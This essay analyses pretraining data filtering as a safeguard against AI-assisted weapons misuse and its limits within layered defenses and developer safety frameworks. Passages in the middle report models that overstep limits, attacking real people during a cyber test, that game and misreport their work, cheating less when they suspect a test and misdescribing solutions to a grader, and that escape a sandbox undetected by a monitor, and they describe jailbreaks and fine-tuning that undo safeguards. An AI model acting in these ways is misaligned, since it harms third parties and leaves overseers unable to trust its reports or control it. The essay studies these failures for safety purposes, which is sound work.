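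The guide also advises developers to demonstrate a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even the easy versions is probably a long way from managing the hard one. This works well for a model that is weak at everything, like GPT-2. But a strong filtered model may be able to plan experiments and write code, and lack only certain facts. It could seem far from dangerous when it works from memory, then become dangerous as soon as someone pastes in the right paper. A developer would have to measure the margin with the missing material supplied, and it might be very small.

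*Safety Cases* discusses filtering under control arguments, which claim that a system can't cause harm given the restrictions around it. The developer would keep checking whether the system had relearned the missing facts, and would erase them again if it had. Control arguments assume that the weights are secure, so this approach doesn't help a developer who wants to publish them.

Inability arguments are popular because they are fairly simple. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays one out for cyberattacks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects the earliest safety cases to rely on them, but doubts that they will remain the main kind as models become more capable. Filtering is appealing partly because it might let a developer keep making this argument about a model that is very capable in other ways. But the argument is most likely to be wrong for such a model, because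 a more capable model can do more with whatever the filter missed or a user supplies.

### Whether better tests would solve the problem

Someone defending filtering could reply that the fault lies with the tests, since a weak test makes any safeguard look better than it is. *The WMDP Benchmark*, for example, described its unlearning method as robust to attack, partly because an automated jailbreak had failed to get an answer from the model after more than seven hours. The team had tried this on one biology question and one computer security question. The paper also acknowledged that the method didn't stop people from restoring the knowledge by further training, and later researchers who tested unlearning that way found that it was often easy to undo. Better tests showed how weak unlearning could be, and they could do the same for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues have already done some of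 this by removing the shortcut questions, attacking their own models and publishing the open-book result.

Better reporting would also help. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered harmful content, and hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular, from the training data of its open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes filtering for harmful content, but this meant removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar material. The developers left tailored detection of individual harms for the future. A customer who reads only that a company filtered out harmful content can't tell which kind of filtering it did. The company could make this clear in a paragraph that names the subjects it removed and gives the scores with filtering, without filtering and expected from guessing.

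This reply is convincing about multiple-choice tests and vague announcements, but less so about the evidence that matters most, because that evidence is expensive to produce. A proper comparison requires an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, which means paying for pretraining twice. O'Brien's team had a $476,000 computing contract for their pretraining runs, even though their models were small. The laboratory trial involved 153 people for eight weeks and was still too small to give a clear answer.

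No test can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. A developer might test a filtered model thoroughly, report the results honestly and publish the weights, and a year later someone might find a much easier way to restore the missing knowledge. The results would have been accurate when the developer ran the test, but anyone who took them as a lasting assurance would be wrong, and the developer couldn't recall the model. The developer could avoid misleading people by claiming only that the unmodified model gave little help from memory on certain tests, but that claim is too narrow to justify publishing the weights.

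## Filtering as one layer of several

Most people who defend filtering accept that a determined attacker can get around it. Their main reply to the charge of obscurity is that filtering doesn't have to work alone. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, concludes that data curation is not enough by itself, because a filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt. The paper recommends defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Safety engineers also call this the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

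NIST's advice to give server directories unusual names follows similar reasoning, since the administrator has other protections that still work once an attacker learns the names. A critic who considers filtering a form of obscurity would still have no reason to object to it, as long as the other safeguards hold when filtering fails.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Suppose that a company keeps a filtered model on its own servers and adds refusal training and a misuse classifier. Some of its users want help with a weapon. In this made-up example, filtering fails against 20 percent of them, meaning that the model could give them useful help despite the missing documents. Refusal training fails against 10 percent and the classifier against 5 percent, counting anyone who gets past on any attempt. If the failures are independent, so that beating one safeguard makes a person no more likely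 to beat another, the share who beat all three is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one person in a thousand. Without the filter, the share would be 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200. So even a filter that fails a fifth of the time stops four out of five of the people whom the other safeguards would let through.

Real safeguards are rarely independent. A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several of them at once. With a 1 percent chance of something that defeats all three, the total becomes

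0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

which is 11 times as high. Nearly all of it now comes from the common cause, so a better filter would hardly help. Cutting the filter's failure rate from 20 percent to 2 percent would lower the total only from 0.0110 to 0.0101.

Filtering is worth much more if the common cause defeats the other two safeguards and leaves the filter's effect in place.

| | Share who succeed without filtering | Share who succeed with filtering |
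|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 1% chance that one cause defeats refusal and the classifier | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 1% chance that one cause defeats every safeguard | 0.015 | 0.011 |

Filtering still cuts the number of successes by four fifths in the second row, but by only about a quarter in the third.

A developer can't find out which row applies by testing each safeguard separately. If all it knows is that they fail 20, 10 and 5 percent of the time, the share of people who beat all three could be anything from zero to 5 percent. The worst case would occur if everyone who beats the classifier also beats the other two, which is not far-fetched, because someone skilled enough to do the first may well be able to do the rest. To get the real figure, the developer has to test each safeguard on the people who have already got past the others:

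P(all fail) = P(refusal fails) × P(classifier fails, given that refusal failed) × P(filtering fails, given that both failed)

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results that allow a rough calculation of this kind for two safeguards, though filtering is not one of them. They come from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64 percent of its runs. When it did try, 45 percent of its attempts in the weakest sandbox got out without setting off an alarm. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, then

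0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

so about 16 percent of runs in the weakest sandbox ended in an undetected escape. This multiplication doesn't assume independence, because the 45 percent covers only runs in which the model had not refused. Nobody appears to have published equivalent figures for filtering, refusal training and a misuse classifier together.

### Which failures the layers share

The 1 percent in the example is arbitrary. How likely a common-cause failure really is depends on what goes wrong, and the safeguards overlap more in some cases than in others. These are rough judgments:

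| What happens | Filtering | Refusal training | Misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user finds a jailbreak | Holds | Fails | May fail |
| A user pastes in a missing paper | Fails | May hold | May hold |
| The model works out the missing facts | Fails | May hold | May hold |
| Someone fine-tunes public weights on harmless text | Holds | May fail | Absent |
| Someone fine-tunes public weights on the missing papers | Fails | Probably fails | Absent |
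| The developer overlooks a hazardous topic | Fails | May fail | Probably fails |

Filtering adds most against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak can't give a model's weights the contents of a virology paper that was filtered out of its training data. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in minutes, but needed several hours with a later generation of models. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, though plenty of attackers have that much time. A universal jailbreak is also a common cause of failure across layers, since it can defeat a model's refusals on many subjects and perhaps its classifier too.

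When a user pastes in the paper, the filter no longer helps, but the classifier has more to detect. A vague question about a virus may look innocent, but it looks much less so when attached to a paper on making the virus more transmissible. The layers might therefore stop more attacks than they would if they failed independently, since the act that defeats the filter makes the classifier more likely to work. But vaccine researchers have good reasons to paste in virology papers, and a classifier that blocked all such papers would make the model useless for their work.

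Fine-tuning on the missing papers is the worst case. One training run, which Maiwald and colleagues priced at about $50 for O'Brien's models, can both restore the knowledge and wear away the refusals, and there is no classifier to get past. Anyone with the papers and moderate skill can choose to do this, so it makes little sense to assign this common cause of failure a small fixed probability, as one might for a power failure.

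Filtering is most useful when a model's weights are public, but that is also when the fewest other layers are available, which complicates the reply. Some obstacles outside the model remain, such as the difficulty of laboratory work and any restrictions on hazardous data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the risk from an open-weight model depends partly on other people's resources and goals, which its developer doesn't control. They suggest that managing that risk may take monitoring and other measures beyond the safeguards built into the model.

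The last row of the table gives a less obvious common cause, which is that all three safeguards require someone to decide what counts as hazardous. If a developer uses one list of topics to filter the data, write examples for refusal training and train the classifier, anything missing from the list is probably missing from all three. Refusal training may do somewhat better than the others, because a model that has learned to decline many harmful requests might also decline one that nobody listed. Sharing parts between safeguards has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues adapted a misuse classifier to filter training data, which saves work, but a classifier that misses papers in some language during filtering may later miss questions in that language too. A developer could reduce the overlap by having separate teams draw up the lists, though this would take more work.

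### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

O'Brien's team also trained models with both filtering and circuit breaking, two methods with different weaknesses. Fine-tuning on harmless text undoes only circuit breaking, and putting a paper's abstract in the prompt gets around only filtering.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models robust to the attack that puts 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt. It also made them more resistant to direct interference with their activations, and perhaps slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on hazardous papers. On the other tests, the combination did about as well as filtering alone. These results broadly support defense in depth, because each method made up for a particular weakness in the other.

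The team then combined two attacks by fine-tuning the models and also giving them the abstracts. No model resisted, because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, which lets the model make sense of virology again, and the abstract supplies the facts that the filter kept out. A tester who had tried each attack only separately would have concluded that the combined model resisted both well. O'Brien and colleagues say that staged attacks like this may be a weak point of this type of defense in depth.

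The experiment tested only some of the safeguards a company would use. The models had not been trained as assistants, so they had no trained refusals, and the team didn't place a misuse classifier in front of them. The results therefore don't show that filtering and refusal training work equally well together.

Safeguards can interfere with each other. Filtering out toxic text made some models easier to jailbreak after safety training, so one layer raised the failure rate of the next. Simply multiplying the layers' failure rates doesn't account for this effect.

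### Where developers and regulators put filtering

The *gpt-oss* model card, for the model OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025, is a good example of how a company describes these layers. According to the card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data with filters it had built for GPT-4o, so filtering was already part of its process before gpt-oss.

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), a study OpenAI released at the same time, reports that the company also cut several biology-related datasets by about half and trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests. Halving a dataset is blunter than filtering it. If the cut is random, it removes harmless papers along with hazardous ones, and most topics become rarer in the training data but don't disappear.

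The main part of the study examines what happens once these safeguards are gone. OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with web access. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data.

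Like the combined attack that defeated every model in O'Brien's experiment, the biology test includes both further training and a way to look up whatever the filter removed. OpenAI didn't rely on the filter when it assessed how dangerous the published model could become. This is a much better way to use filtering than treating a low score as proof of safety. The study compares the fine-tuned models with other open and closed models, but measuring how much the filter contributed would require putting an unfiltered gpt-oss through the same training.

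European regulators also list filtering as one measure among several. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers the developers of the most advanced models. Its eight examples of safety measures include "filtering and cleaning training data," checking a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting who has access.

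The Code's example of data worth filtering is data that might give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that doesn't faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer, rather than hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that filtering works for facts but apparently not for tendencies. The Code offers this only as an example, so a company could still cite the removal of virology papers under the same heading.

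The Code requires a company's safety measures to withstand pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the company releases the model. A developer that publishes weights would therefore find it hard to count a classifier that runs only on its own servers towards this requirement. The company must also leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents, disables or subverts its safeguards.

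Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report describing every safety measure, its limitations, and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold. For a filtered model, one such condition would be that someone posts a good dataset of the missing text online, and another would be that someone releases a copy of the model with the missing knowledge restored. The Code requires the company to update the report if this happens, but by then people may have downloaded the weights. The Code also leaves it to the company to estimate how often several measures would fail together.

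A company that keeps its model's weights private can use many layers of protection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) divides its mitigations into five groups: model training, safeguards applied while the model is in use, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, control of the AI itself, and a trusted access program. Data filtering doesn't have its own heading but would belong under model training, the only group that can change what the model knows. The other four mostly depend on Google running the model, so they would offer little protection against someone who had stolen the weights.

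### Whether unwillingness is a sounder base than ignorance

A critic might accept all this and still say that filtering is the wrong layer to build on, because it only hides a problem that better training would solve. Pharmacists know which drugs are poisonous and at what dose, and the public relies on their character, not their ignorance. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned virology but refuses to help with weapons seems better than one that lacks the knowledge. It can recognize a dangerous request when someone pastes in a paper, and it might be cautious about a hazard that no filter designer thought of.

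But a pharmacist has usually worked for years without knowing when anyone was checking. The evidence about a model's dispositions comes largely from tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-deployment tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

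It is easy to read too much into the 96 percent figure, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and reject it, or conclude that it is in a test and behave as it would anyway. There is less evidence about whether the suspicion changes its behavior, which is what matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, discusses Anthropic's own figures on this. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly any awareness of being tested seemed to influence the model. The judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

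In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment on a different Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2. Peralice gave the model a task that tempts models to cheat, then repeated the task with one added line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. If a safety test were as recognizable to Fable 5.2 as the labeled task, the test could understate the model's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

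The same post describes how the experimenter was nearly falsely reassured. Fable 5.2 had hardly cheated in most parts of a larger benchmark, and it seemed possible that Anthropic had solved the problem. The automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but even these looked like grader errors because the model's account of its work sounded so honest. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its solutions.

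A model's stated values can also be a poor guide to its actions. During a cybersecurity test by AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people and organizations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the testers had sanctioned in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the additional cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Without those layers, safety depended mostly on the model's dispositions, which failed in about a fifth of the runs.

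*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An evaluator who relied on the model's answers would have been badly misled. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

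Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models could be better trained, or they could be more aware of being tested. If they are just more aware of being tested, the improvement may be much smaller outside the tests.

One answer is to rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring while people use the model. A monitor can check both the reasoning a model writes out and its actions. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the team expected. Models can now do more without writing anything down. Without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would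 take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

Most of this evidence concerns models that cheat or attack computer systems while carrying out a task, so it bears only indirectly on whether a model will refuse to help someone make a virus more dangerous. Refusals are also easier to test, because a tester who obtains a harmful answer has found a real failure, whatever the model suspected at the time. Testers who obtain no harmful answers have only weak evidence that the model is safe.

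Filtering has an advantage here because a model that never learned a fact can't reveal it just because it believes nobody is watching. But a low score on a knowledge test might also come from a model that is holding back. Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on this possibility, covering evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Fine-tuning on harmless text can help distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, because a model that was deliberately hiding what it knew might start to reveal it after the training, as the models with circuit breaking did. Nobody has shown that this check would work on a model as capable as Mythos 5.2.

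## Whether developers relax other safeguards on filtered models

The case for filtering as one layer of several depends on the developer keeping the other layers as strong as they would have been without it. But developers might put less effort into refusal training and misuse classifiers for a model that seems to know little about weapons. People at the company may take less care because they feel safer, which is called risk compensation. Or the company's safety policy may require fewer safeguards for a model that does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so the model could end up with less protection even if everyone follows the policy carefully.

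### Feeling safer

The usual example of risk compensation is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how often drivers do this and whether it cancels much of the benefit of safer cars. Even a clear answer would be a poor guide to AI companies, because they have more reason than drivers to compensate. A driver who speeds may well be hurt in a crash, but if a company drops a safeguard and someone misuses its model, most of the harm falls on strangers. The company also saves the cost of running a classifier and annoys fewer customers with refusals.

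It is also easier to catch a company relaxing its safeguards because of filtering. Drivers adjust their speed without thinking, but a company has to discuss removing a classifier, and somebody probably writes down the reasons. An outside evaluator who could read those documents might find out whether filtering was one of the reasons.

Safeguards can also get weaker without anyone deciding to weaken them. Suppose that separate teams handle the filter, the refusal training and the classifier. Each team knows that its mistakes matter only if the other two safeguards also fail, so each tests its own work a little less. In the earlier made-up example, the three safeguards failed against 20, 10 and 5 percent of the people seeking help with a weapon, and one person in a thousand beat all three. If every team lets its failure rate double, the share becomes

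0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008

or eight in a thousand. Refusal training and a classifier with no filter, run by teams that took full care, would have let through only five in a thousand. The company would have been better off without the filter, even though the filter still stops 60 percent of the people who reach it. Nobody would necessarily notice, either, because it takes a couple of hundred test attacks to tell a 5 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one with any confidence.

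### Falling below a capability threshold

The leading developers publish safety frameworks under which they test what a model can do and add protections if it reaches a threshold. If a model does worse on the tests because of filtering, the framework could also require fewer protections.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) shows the link most clearly. Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A newer, lower threshold covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. If a model reaches neither of these thresholds, nor any for other risks, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment,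 reasoning that such a model shouldn't be able to contribute much to a serious attack.

When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google has to develop safeguards against the relevant ability, test them, and have an internal body approve the remaining risk before releasing the model externally. For the main thresholds, it also has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Google can skip these steps for a model below all the thresholds, although it notes that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter measures than the framework specifies.

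Filtering can exempt a model from Google's safeguard requirements only if it doesn't count as a mitigation. Google first assesses the risk a model would pose without appropriate mitigations. If filtering were one, Google would have to estimate what the model could have done had its data not been filtered, and filtering couldn't lower the requirements. But Google divides mitigations into security mitigations, which protect the weights from theft, and deployment mitigations, which include safety fine-tuning and monitoring. Filtering doesn't fit neatly into either category. Google's tests also measure the model as trained, not as it would have been with unfiltered data. On the most natural reading, then, a filtered model's requirements are based on the capabilities it has after filtering.

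That is reasonable for a model that is weak at everything, but not for a strong one whose users can supply what it lacks. Google's testing rules partly deal with this by having testers try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with it. The filtered model may reach the threshold if those tools include a search engine and a folder of virology papers, but it probably won't if the testers give it only multiple-choice questions.

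The timing of the tests matters too. Google assesses a new model before its first outside release, and reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier judgment. But someone could post a good collection of the missing papers without Google changing its model. Google says it reviews outside evaluations and post-launch evidence where appropriate, which might reveal this. A commentary on the framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement overall but criticizes it for still relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside. This is a particular problem for filtered models, because deciding how much help testers should give them takes judgment.

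Anthropic's rules used to work in much the same way. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, the company could release a model with the weaker ASL-2 protections if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed the stronger ASL-3 protections.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is harder to get around by filtering, though probably not impossible. It applies ASL-3 protections to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as the company's first constitutional classifiers, access controls, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security for the weights. Anthropic promises to keep its measures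 at least as robust over time, so it can't easily use a new filter to justify a worse classifier. However, the promise applies to models that reach this capability threshold, and a filter might keep a future model below it.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry deal with filtered models somewhat better. For the more serious threshold, where a model could stand in for scarce experts in designing new weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer should argue that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing or modifying the weights. Fine-tuning a filtered model on the missing papers modifies it, so a developer couldn't meet this standard by citing the original model's low score. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

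OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a threshold of the same kind. The company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. A filter that kept a model just below High would therefore remove the High threshold's condition on release. These rules may change soon, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework.

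A company may sincerely believe that a model is below a threshold because its testers didn't try hard enough to bring out what the model could do. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or picking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Testers of a filtered model could make a similar omission by not giving it the missing text, and that would be easy to defend because the filter was meant to keep that text from the model.

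### How much relaxation cancels the benefit

Some relaxation can leave a filtered model safer than an unfiltered one, and simple arithmetic gives the limit. Let r be the share of people seeking help with a weapon who get past an unfiltered model's refusals, and suppose that all of them then get useful help. With filtering, let f be the share of people past the refusals whom the model can still help. Finally, let r′ be the share who get past the refusals after the developer has relaxed them. Filtering reduces the number of people who get useful help only while

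f × r′ < r

If r is 0.05 and f is 0.2, the benefit disappears when r′ reaches 0.25. At that point, five times as many people get an answer, but only a fifth of them get a useful one.

The danger is that the developer misjudges f. Suppose it believes f is 0.05. It could then drop refusal training entirely, so that r′ is 1, and expect 5 percent of these people to succeed, as before. If f is really 0.5, half of them succeed, ten times the original risk.

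The same thing happens with any values. Write f̂ for the developer's estimate of f. A developer who uses up the whole expected benefit relaxes refusals until r′ = r / f̂, and the share of people who actually succeed is

f × r / f̂ = r × (f / f̂)

so any error in the estimate passes straight through to the risk. If the filter is three times as leaky as the developer thinks, the risk triples. A developer who leaves the refusals alone doesn't have this problem. The share who succeed is then f × r, which can't be more than r, however wrong the estimate was. (This assumes that filtering doesn't itself make refusals easier to get past, as filtering out toxic text sometimes seems to.)

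The table gives the percentage of people who would succeed, starting from 5 percent for the unfiltered model.

| How often the filter fails | Refusals unchanged (r′ = 0.05) | Refusals relaxed (r′ = 0.25) | No refusals (r′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 100% | 5 | 25 | 100 |

Even a small doubt about the filter should put a developer off dropping refusals. Say that it is 90 percent sure that f is 0.05 but allows a 10 percent chance that it is 0.5. The average is

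0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

so without refusals it should expect nearly twice the original risk. More than half of that comes from the unlikely case. A developer would need to be very sure of its filter to ignore it, and the published tests don't justify that much confidence. O'Brien's filtered models scored at chance in one format of a test and well above chance in another.

The bottom row of the table matters because f can change after release. A filter might fail against 5 percent of people at launch and against nearly everyone who downloads a restored copy a year later. On the company's own servers, f could rise sharply when the model is connected to a search engine. If the product team that adds the search engine doesn't know that refusals were relaxed because of the filter, nobody may think to tighten them again.

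Thresholds make things worse because they turn a small change in ability into a large change in safeguards. For example, an unfiltered model might be slightly above a threshold, so that the developer would have to add a classifier and 5 percent of attackers would succeed. A weak filter that fails half the time brings the model slightly below the threshold, so the developer leaves out the classifier. A quarter of attackers now get past the remaining safeguards, and the filter fails against half of those, so 12.5 percent succeed. If the filter failed only 10 percent of the time, 2.5 percent would succeed, which is fewer than with the classifier and no filter. Under a threshold system, the main worry is therefore a mediocre filter that is just good enough to make the model test below the threshold.

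The formula leaves out at least two effects. People who get past strong refusals are mostly skilled and persistent, and also good at finding the papers that filtering removed. Weaker refusals let through many less capable people, against whom filtering should work better, so f probably falls as r′ rises, which would make relaxation less dangerous than the table suggests. But more people may try to misuse a model known never to refuse, and the table gives only the share who succeed, not the number.

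### What developers have done

Public evidence on whether filtering has changed how developers treat their other safeguards is mostly indirect. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss but kept its refusal training and worst-case tests, which doesn't look like risk compensation. But as with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, we can't tell from this whether OpenAI would have published the weights without the filter.

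OpenAI has added safeguards to its more recent models as their abilities have grown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, says that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a series of protections, starting with sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and finally measures against misuse once outsiders have access. The threshold worked as intended for Astra, but the same rule would not require the stronger safeguards for a filtered model that scored below it, so Astra is weak evidence about how OpenAI would treat such a model.

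Anthropic, whose researchers published one of the two detailed filtering experiments, has continued to strengthen its classifiers against jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early, with an automated system that it compared with several months of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. This work suggests that promising results with filtering have not made the company complacent about misuse classifiers.

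Anthropic's chief executive has also argued for more caution generally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers largely control the danger of people using AI to make biological weapons, because they choose the safeguards and the tests. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company has paused model launches and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. It also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Such delays can put a company behind its competitors, because by Amodei's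 account American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

These costly actions are evidence against the idea that safety measures generally make developers careless, but they provide little evidence about filtering in particular. Anthropic delayed pretraining to protect the weights and improve alignment, and neither purpose has much to do with leaving virology out of the training data.

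A clearer example of a developer loosening its commitments comes from Anthropic, though filtering wasn't the reason. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

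Competition may weaken safeguards more than the false sense of security that a filter gives developers, and the two can combine. When Google decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it can consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. If a company publishes a filtered open-weight model and somebody posts a copy with the missing knowledge restored, other developers could cite that copy as a reason to put weaker safeguards on their own, unrelated models.

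Comparing how the same company treats filtered and unfiltered models would provide better evidence. If a developer published refusal rates and classifier coverage from before and after it began filtering, a fall in either would be some evidence that it had relaxed other safeguards. Records of release decisions would be better still, because they might show whether anyone argued that the filter made another safeguard unnecessary.

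### When relaxing a safeguard is reasonable

Defenders of filtering can reply that relaxing a safeguard isn't always a failure. Refusals and classifiers get in the way of students, doctors and vaccine researchers with no bad intentions. If filtering has made a model less dangerous, a developer might fairly let it refuse less often. With r at 0.05 and f at 0.2, the developer could let r′ be 0.1, twice r, and the share of attackers who succeed would still be 0.02, less than half of what it was without the filter. Keeping every other safeguard unchanged would make the model less useful for the sake of safety that nobody had previously thought necessary.

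Developers already relax some safeguards when they have another to rely on. In its 2024 plans for stronger protections, Anthropic described vetting partners for trustworthiness and the value of their work, which would act as a "compensating control" when a partner needed the standard safeguards adjusted. For example, a vaccine laboratory that passed the vetting might have fewer answers blocked.

I would expect the gain from relaxing refusals on a filtered model to be smaller than it sounds, though.

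If a student asks a virology question of a model trained without virology data, and no classifier blocks it, the model will often give a vague or wrong answer, which may be worse than a refusal for a student who believes it. Relaxing the classifier is more useful in neighboring subjects such as general biology, where the model can still answer correctly but an overly strict classifier blocks it. A developer could relax the classifier for those subjects and keep it strict for virology. The strict classifier would then still apply when someone pastes in a virology paper that was filtered out of the training data, which is when the filtering no longer helps.

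It also matters whether the developer can undo the change. A company that runs a model on its own servers can loosen the refusals and tighten them again if the filter lets more through than expected, so the mistake might last a few weeks. Publishing the weights because the model was filtered also relaxes a safeguard, but nobody can undo it, so that decision requires a much more cautious estimate of f.

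### Rules that could limit relaxation

The most direct rule would be to treat filtering as a mitigation and base the required safeguards on what the model could do without it. A filter could then add protection but never replace another safeguard. Following this rule literally would require training an unfiltered version of every model, which no company is likely to pay for. A cheaper approximation is to fine-tune a copy of the filtered model on the missing text, give it search tools, and compare its capabilities with the threshold. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. The rule is probably too strict for a weak model on a well-guarded server, but it suits open weights, because anyone who downloads them can also fine-tune the model and give it search tools.

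Anthropic's promise to keep its measures equally or more robust suggests a milder rule, under which a developer couldn't weaken an existing safeguard without publishing a reason. If the reason was a filter, the developer would have to state its estimate of f, how it made the estimate, and how high f could go before the change stopped being worthwhile. In the example where r′ rises from 0.05 to 0.1, that limit is 0.5. The developer would have to check the estimate again if it connected the model to a search engine or learned that someone had posted a restored copy. The rule would take very little work to follow, and it would stop a product team from removing the basis for a decision it didn't know about.

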